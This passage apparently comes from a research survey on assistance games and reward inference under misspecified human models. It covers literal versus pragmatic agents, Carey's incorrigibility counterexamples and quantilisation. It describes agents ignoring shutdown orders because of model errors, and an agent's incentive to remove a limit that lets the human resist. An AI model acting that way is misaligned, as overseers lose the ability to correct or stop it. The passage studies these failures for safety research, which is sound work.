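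*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list. Its *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add that it should contain no dairy. The agent's reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied.

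Exact inference is intractable in this game, so Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals after each round of dialogue, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the language model picks the more likely of two sets of goals, and GOOD ranks the sets by how often they are picked. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that its beliefs converge.

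A separate test of the ranking used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the correct answer, ranking by pairs was right every time, while asking a language model directly was right 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, the correct answer could be missing from the list, and ranking by pairs was not clearly better than the other methods. It was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for the others.

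GOOD did better in full conversations about shopping, household tasks and coding. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, with modest overhead per round. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, so these results are weak evidence of how often the method finds a goal that a real person has not mentioned.

### A teacher taken for an expert, or the reverse

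Even when the agent considers the right goals, it can be wrong about whether the human is teaching. Malik and colleagues tested this in the cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated human either taught, as in the optimal policy pair, or acted like an expert cooking alone, and was either fully rational or Boltzmann-rational ("noisy" in the table). They trained four agents, each to expect a different one of these four kinds of human, then paired every agent with every kind of human. The table gives the percentage of meals made correctly.

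| Actual human | Agent expects teacher | Expects noisy teacher | Expects expert | Expects noisy expert | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Expert | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Noisy expert | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the agent's model of it. An agent that mistook a teacher for an expert still cooked every meal correctly. Only the agent that expected a noisy expert did noticeably worse with teachers. With an expert, the agent that wrongly expected a teacher scored 74 per cent, against 70 for the agent with the correct model. A best response to the correct model should do at least as well as any other policy, so this difference is probably due to chance. A follow-up with ten kinds of human, some of whom had a bias towards waiting, showed the same pattern.

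Milli and Dragan prove a more general result about the two mistakes. Call an agent *literal* if its policy is the best response to a human who doesn't teach, and *pragmatic* if it is the best response to one who does. Let U(human, agent) be the reward a pair earns together. Then

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic agent is the best response to the teacher. The middle one assumes that the teacher does at least as well with a literal agent as the non-teacher does, which is the purpose of teaching. The last holds because the literal agent is the best response to the non-teacher. So in any game where both players share the reward, mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher never leads to a lower reward than the opposite mistake.

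In one example, an agent watches a human to learn whether people may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a non-teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. A literal agent, which assumes the human is not teaching, concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. A pragmatic agent, which assumes the human is teaching, becomes certain that it is forbidden.

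The difference can last. Suppose both agents assume the human slips one time in a hundred, the grass is allowed, and the human isn't teaching. For the pragmatic agent, each walk on the pavement multiplies the odds that the grass is forbidden by 99, and each walk on the grass divides them by 99. The human does both equally often, so the agent keeps swinging between being nearly certain that the grass is allowed and nearly certain that it is forbidden. For the literal agent, each walk on the pavement only doubles the odds and each walk on the grass divides them by 50, so it soon learns the truth, as it also does when the human is teaching.

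Milli and Dragan then used the demonstrations of 60 people from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which an agent has to identify one of eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, the literal agent was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pragmatic agent was with people who weren't. But the literal agent was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching.

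One reason may be that people who are asked to teach don't always teach as the model predicts. The teaching model was a better fit than the non-teaching model for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal agent's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic agent would still have been ahead at 90 per cent.

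Giving the pragmatic agent a model that predicts people better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan show that it can even make inference worse. Their numerical example can be restated with nine cooks who each add one ingredient. Of the three who want a sandwich, two start with bread and one with meat. Of the six who want soup, two start with meat and four with a tomato. Two models make the same predictions about the sandwich cooks but different predictions about the soup cooks.

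| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soup cook starts with meat | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Soup cook starts with a tomato | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of soup after seeing meat | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Model A matches the data exactly and gives it four times the probability that model B does. But model B is better at inferring the meal, because it gives soup a probability of 2/3 after meat, and two of the three cooks who started with meat wanted soup. The probabilities model B gives to the nine true meals multiply to 4/27, against 1/8 for model A. The paper has 8/81 instead of 4/27, which must be a slip because it would reverse the result. However, the example depends on a wrong prior, whose error model B's own error happens to cancel. Both models start from even odds, although twice as many cooks want soup. With the right prior, model A would also give soup a probability of 2/3 after meat.

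In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a pragmatic agent leaves the human more control, and they illustrated this with a block-building game. Milli and Dragan compare average rewards for a given kind of human behaviour, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask which outcomes the human could bring about if she chose to. Their proof covers all action-separable games, in which the human can reveal her goal with her first action without losing any reward. But the proof assumes perfectly rational players, and the human gains the extra control only if she has learned the signals. A literal reading therefore seems safer when the agent meets strangers and can watch them for a while. The case for a pragmatic reading is stronger when the same person uses the agent repeatedly and has only one chance to show what she wants.

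### Losing the reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that an agent that is unsure of the reward has a reason to let the human switch it off, because the human's decision to do so is evidence about the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this reason can disappear if the agent's model contains a mistake.

In one of Carey's games, a safe action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action therefore earns 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, so the agent expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54. The human can order the agent to shut down, which earns 0.

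Her order can only change the faulty agent's belief about θ. But with the wrong sign, the agent rates the risky action above shutting down for both values of θ, so no belief gives it a reason to obey. In 5 per cent of games, the agent has the wrong sign and θ is 1. Losing 50 in each of those games lowers the average reward by 2.5, and the expected reward is −1.05 even if everything goes perfectly in the other games.

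A wrong prior has the same effect. If the agent had the right formula but was certain that θ was 0, it would expect to earn 2 from the risky action and would ignore the order. More evidence doesn't bring the agent's belief closer to the truth in either case.

A designer might try to detect such mistakes by checking how well the agent's model predicts the human. Under one proposal from 2017, the agent follows the human's orders for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if it has predicted them accurately. Carey gives a counterexample in which the agent's model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, which the agent always carries out in the bad way. The human orders the good action every time. The agent predicts this perfectly, passes the trial and then does the bad action forever, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

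### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors

Without further assumptions, an agent cannot infer both a human's reward function and a correct model of her from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a human by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

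Suppose a cook always makes soup, and the agent already knows exactly what she does in every state. It could explain her behaviour in any of these ways:

| Her planner | Her reward function |
| --- | --- |
| chooses well | soup is good |
| chooses as badly as possible | soup is bad |
| makes soup whatever she wants | everything is worth 0 |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | each action she takes is worth 1, all others 0 |

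The human in the last section chose well, and observing her under different transition probabilities could resolve many of the ambiguities about her preferences. This may not work when the agent's model of her is wrong. In every kitchen, a cook who chooses as badly as possible will behave the same way as a cook who has the opposite preferences and chooses as well as possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the cook's behaviour, and the last two explanations in the table need little more than that. Reversing both planner and reward adds only two minus signs, so wanting soup and wanting to avoid it are about equally simple explanations. A realistic account of a person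 would need much more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs assume a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are not among the simplest, and support this with informal arguments.

The agent therefore needs assumptions that it can't learn from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. This section's first example makes one such assumption, that the human has a 10 per cent chance of acting against her preferences, and the agent's belief of 0.9 depends entirely on it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

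The Boltzmann formula is another such assumption. It makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which rules out the cook who chooses as badly as possible, but it can mislead the agent when the human has an ordinary bias. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted human goes to a nearby reward because another one is too far away for her to consider. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. In their simulations, using the wrong model of the human harmed the agent's inferences far more than the human having one bias rather than another.

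### Which errors more data corrects

Over many actions, the agent's belief moves towards the goal that best predicts the human's behaviour. More data therefore makes up for a wrong model of the human only if that goal is the true one. This is the case when the literal agent watches a teacher walk on the grass. When the pragmatic agent watches a non-teacher, both goals predict the behaviour equally well on average, so its belief never settles on either.

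If the true goal isn't on the agent's list of possible goals, its belief usually settles on the closest one listed, so the agent must also be able to add goals. If the agent mistakes a means for an end, more comparisons of the same kind only make it surer of the wrong rewards. Different evidence could help if the agent's model allows for the human planning ahead. For example, if the human stops taking the bus when the concert is cancelled, she probably wasn't taking it for its own sake. If the reward formula has a sign error, or the human may be acting against her own preferences, the correction has to come from outside the behaviour the agent is interpreting.

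No human model will be exactly right, so it also matters how much harm a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model guarantees a smaller maximum error. Their experiments with simulated and human data support the theory.

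## Changes that make a lasting mistake less likely or less costly

A designer who finds that an agent could settle in the wrong state can change what it observes, what it considers possible, how it chooses or how far it can overrule the human. The two-state example is a hard test for all four changes. In it, the agent is 90 per cent sure that the human prefers s₂, nothing it sees can change this belief, and it always chooses a₂. If the human prefers s₁, she loses the full reward at every step.

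### Adding reports from elsewhere

Suppose someone in s₁ can tell the agent which state the human prefers. Each report is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the agent must be in s₁ to hear it. A step in s₁ has an expected reward of 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the agent gives up 0.8 in expected reward on the step when it hears the first report.

Each report for a state multiplies that state's odds by 9. The agent starts with odds of 9:1 for s₂, so one report for s₁ lowers its belief in s₂ to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.1. Because a single report for s₁ only makes the agent indifferent, an agent that looks only one report ahead never asks, however patient it is.

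| Plan | Expected return, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in s₂ | 9 | 90 |
| Hear one report, then decide | 8.2 | 89.2 |
| Hear another if the first names s₁, then decide | 8.8 | 96.3 |
| Stay in s₁ until the reports for s₂ lead by one | 8.8 | 97.8 |

An agent that plans two reports ahead does ask when γ = 0.99. The first report is s₁ 18 per cent of the time, and the agent can then wait for another without expecting to lose reward, since both states look equally good. The plan in the last row is the best one for γ = 0.99 and lowers the chance of a lasting mistake from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, though a human who prefers s₁ still ends up in s₂ one time in nine. Asking is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.92, so an agent with γ = 0.9 should stay where it is.

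This problem is well known in medical diagnosis. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991, point out that an expert system that considers tests one at a time may reject them all, even though a pair of tests would be worth the cost. Checking every sequence of tests would take too long, so they rank the tests and value the best one, the best two, the best three and so on as groups. If any group is worth its cost, the system runs the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation. For large groups, they approximate the sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios with a normal distribution.

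*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies the same difficulty in choosing the best of several alternatives, where an extra observation can be worth more than the one before it. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) compares running a single noisy experiment to judging a baseball player on one turn at bat, and recommends calculating the value of several repeats together.

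Another solution is to change the form of the evidence. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that even a small amount of evidence has positive value if it takes the best form for the decision, before subtracting whatever is given up to obtain it. For example, suppose s₁ has a bell that rings on half of visits if the human prefers s₁ and never rings if she prefers s₂. Measured by mutual information, one visit gives the agent slightly less information than one report does (0.19 bits against 0.21). But a ring shows for certain that she prefers s₁, so with γ = 0.99 a single visit raises the expected return from 90 to about 94, and even an agent that looks only one observation ahead would make it.

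All of this assumes that errors in the reports are independent. If one person gives every report and is either always right or always wrong, the second report only repeats the first. The agent's belief then never falls below 0.5, and asking has no value.

The agent also has to visit states that provide evidence. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies problems in which the agent sees its reward only under certain conditions. In one, it must push a button to turn on monitoring. Pushing the button lowers its reward, but the agent can't learn the best policy otherwise. A designer could also order the agent to visit s₁ every hundred steps. This would reduce reward by about 0.008 per step at first, and the agent wouldn't have to work out for itself that the visits are useful.

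Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, suggest a stricter rule, in which a state that looks good gets no high reward until data from other, trusted situations confirm it. They argue that corrupt data are dangerous mainly when they encourage the agent to keep collecting them. Otherwise the agent eventually moves on, and people can correct it through a channel that works. The two-state example has such a loop, because what the agent sees in s₂ is its reason to stay there. Requiring confirmation breaks the loop, but if no confirmation is available in s₁, the agent stays in s₁. With γ = 0.9, that lowers its expected return from 9 to 1.

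### Giving misreading some prior weight

The agent can consider that it may be misreading the human only if its model includes this possibility. Let κ describe which states are corrupt, and let C(â | a, s, κ) be the probability that the agent sees â when she does a. The probability of what it sees is then

P(â | s, θ, κ) = Σ_a C(â | a, s, κ) π_H(a | s, θ)

The agent keeps a joint belief over θ, κ and anything else it doesn't know, such as p in the two-state example, and updates that belief with Bayes' rule.

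In that example, let c be the prior probability that s₂ is corrupt. The agent's belief that she prefers s₁ settles at c. If c is below 0.5, the agent still chooses a₂. If c is above 0.5, it moves to s₁ for good, which is the wrong choice nine times in ten if s₂ is in fact corrupt only one time in ten. Without further evidence, c only determines whether the agent fails a human who prefers s₁ or one who prefers s₂.

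The weight matters once some observation separates the hypotheses. Suppose a single visit to s₁ would reveal her preference for certain. The visit loses 1 − 2c in expected reward and later gains γc/(1 − γ), so the agent should go if

c > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

This threshold is about 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore needs only a small prior weight, provided there is something to check.

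The designer also has to model the right kind of sensor error, because treating a persistent fault as ordinary noise can make the agent's mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the model assumes that noise swaps her action one time in ten, independently at each step, while the camera in s₂ in fact swaps it every time. The agent keeps seeing h₂. Once it has seen the players both move and stay, the only remaining explanations are that she prefers s₂, or that she prefers s₁ and noise has swapped her action every time. Each sighting multiplies the odds of s₂ by 9. After three sightings, the agent gives s₁ a probability of 1 in 730, and even with γ = 0.99 it wouldn't visit s₁ to learn her preference for certain. An agent that allowed for a persistent fault would still put the odds of s₂ at 9:1.

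### Choosing at random among good-enough states

If better evidence isn't available, the agent can optimise less hard. With *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent chooses at random from the good options instead of taking the one that looks best. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there.

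They assume the same easy environment as in their negative results, with at most q corrupt states and at most a fraction δ of the states worth less than δ. If the agent sets δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

This is Theorem 23. Suppose 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt. Then δ is 0.968, and at least 64 states pass the threshold. The agent picks a corrupt state at most about 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise it earns at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. An agent that picks the state with the highest expected true reward can lose almost 1 per step under the same conditions. If no states are corrupt, the quantilising agent loses little, at most 0.032 per step.

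Choosing at random helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent most prefers to visit. If corrupt states were scattered at random, the agent would gain nothing from choosing this way.

Common ways to add randomness don't give the same protection, because they randomise over actions rather than states. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one, while a softmax agent uses the Boltzmann formula to give better-looking actions a higher probability. In Everitt and colleagues' Example 24, one action leads to a good state worth 1 − ε (here ε is just a small number), and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks worth 1 but is worth 0. With 100 actions, a random action reaches the good state one time in a hundred. Both agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state and lose almost 1 − ε per step. A quantilising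 agent with δ of at most 1/2 chooses between the two states with equal probability and loses half as much.

Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest 0.1. They compared quantilisation with ε-greedy and softmax versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from observed rewards. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

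| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The ε-greedy agent had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, so the problem didn't show in its own data. Choosing evenly among the tiles above the threshold would earn an average true reward of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The quantilising agents came close to this with two or four goal tiles, but did far worse with one goal tile and a high threshold. Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

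Few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among policies with separate sources of reward. The sources must be separate because many high-reward policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, which would make a random choice among them inadequate. The general version's guarantee is often weak, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. They are more hopeful about particular cases, such as the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent that gave up 20 per cent of its score could choose from many winning policies.

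Quantilisation fails in the two-state example. The inferred rewards are 0.9 for s₂ and 0.1 for s₁. With one corrupt state out of two, the recommended threshold is 1 − √(1/2) = 0.29, so only s₂ passes and the agent stays there as before. The theorem doesn't apply because a single misread action in s₂ distorts the inferred rewards of both states, and there aren't many good states to choose from. If the designer lowered the threshold to 0.1, the agent would choose either state with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, its expected return would fall from 9 to 5.

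### Holding back when no goal fits

An agent can also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the human did. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this check to a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. Suppose she wants the arm to keep away from her body, but the robot's hypotheses involve only height above the table. If her sideways push also lowers the arm a little, a learner without this check concludes that she wants the cup lower.

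Bobu and colleagues compare her push u_H with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. They estimate her reliability as

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. For an arm with seven joints, suppose her push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 3, β̂ is only 0.5, which suggests that she was trying to correct something else. From β̂ and the change in the path, the robot calculates a probability ρ that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and updates its weights by

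θ′ = θ − α ρ (Φ_H − Φ_R)

Φ_H and Φ_R are the feature totals of the corrected and original paths, and α sets the step size. The minus sign is there because the weights measure costs. This is the ordinary update when ρ = 1, and the robot learns nothing from the push when ρ = 0.

In a study with 12 people, this method significantly reduced regret when the robot didn't know the feature they were correcting (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it did. Participants also reported less unintended learning. But the robot still doesn't find out what the person wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) stresses this limitation in a later version of the method, which also greatly reduced unintended learning.

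Holding back would help when the human's goal is missing from the agent's list, as with the tomato sandwich, but not in the two-state example, because the wrong hypothesis there fits everything the agent sees.

More recent methods use the diagnosis to ask for help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at very different distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these demonstrations improved the robot's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after only watching the robot's current behaviour did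 about as badly. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot discard what it has inferred about the poorly taught features and then ask the person to choose between two paths at a time. In simulations, this did 13 per cent better than a standard method after five questions, and up to 30.8 per cent better in one setting after four. Telling people which feature to focus on also helped in a 12-person study. But in some simulations performance peaked and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others. The robot also throws away good evidence if it misjudges which features were taught badly.

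Discarding a belief can make an agent more willing to ask. If the agent in the two-state example reset its belief to 0.5, it would visit s₁ even if it looked only one report ahead. It would then follow the best plan in the table of reports, worth 97.8 when γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, it would earn 8.8 instead of 9, because it would ask when it shouldn't. But the method of Merker and colleagues wouldn't trigger a reset here, because the agent sees h₂ every time, and such consistency looks like careful teaching.

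Caution can extend to rewards the agent has never seen. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent explores at first and later assumes the worst about any outcome whose reward is still hidden. For example, if a supervisor leaves the room, the agent no longer sees the rewards, even though they and the task are unchanged. This rule deals with missing evidence, not with false evidence like that in s₂.

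### Letting the human's action count

In the two-state example, removing the agent's actions a₁ and a₂ would let the human leave s₂, but a human who prefers s₂ would get stuck in s₁. A milder change would let her resist, so that when the agent forces one state and she takes the action that favours the other, they end up in the other state half of the time.

The agent still begins with a₂. If she prefers s₂, she never resists and they stay there. If she prefers s₁, she does h₁, and sooner or later a₂ fails. The camera may report h₂, but the agent can see where they are. If it knows that a₂ fails only when she resists, it can infer that she prefers s₁, and it chooses a₁ from then on. The expected return rises from 9 to 9.9 when γ = 0.9, and from 90 to 99.9 when γ = 0.99. Even if her resistance worked only one time in ten, the returns would be 9.5 and 99.2. The agent doesn't have to be patient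 or plan ahead, because it gets the evidence while doing what it already thinks best.

The human benefits even if the agent learns nothing. An agent that is certain she prefers s₂, or that thinks a₂ fails at random, will keep choosing a₂, but she still spends half of her steps in s₁. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 5 to her instead of 0.

However, such an agent has a reason to remove the limit. If it is 90 per cent sure that she prefers s₂ and thinks a₂ is malfunctioning, it expects 0.5 per step now and 0.9 if it repairs the fault, so the designer has to put the limit where the agent can't change it. The limit also relies on the human's judgement. It doesn't help a human who acts against her own preferences in s₂, and one who prefers s₂ but resists by mistake will sometimes lose reward.

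The order of moves can also protect her. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a literal agent can complete the wrong shape whatever she does, because it places the last block. If it went first, it could safely place its block at the side, which both shapes need, and she would finish the one she wanted. They would earn the full reward of 2 without the agent having to infer anything. This works because one move suits both goals. Going first could be worse in the kitchen, where a wrong ingredient can spoil the meal.

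The table compares the repairs by the cause of the lasting error.

| Repair | The agent could get evidence, but it costs too much | No observation separates the hypotheses | The agent gives the truth zero probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from elsewhere | helps if they are cheap, or if the agent values several together | helps if their errors are independent | no help |
| Prior weight on misreading | can make checking worthwhile | no help alone | helps if some observation can then reveal the misreading |
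| Quantilisation | helps if good states are common, since the agent visits every state first | limits the loss if good states far outnumber corrupt ones | limits the loss on the same condition |
| Holding back when no goal fits | no help | no help, because a wrong goal fits | limits the damage if the wrong goals fit badly |
| Letting the human resist | provides evidence without a detour | helps if the agent knows why its action failed | the agent doesn't learn, but she sometimes gets her way |
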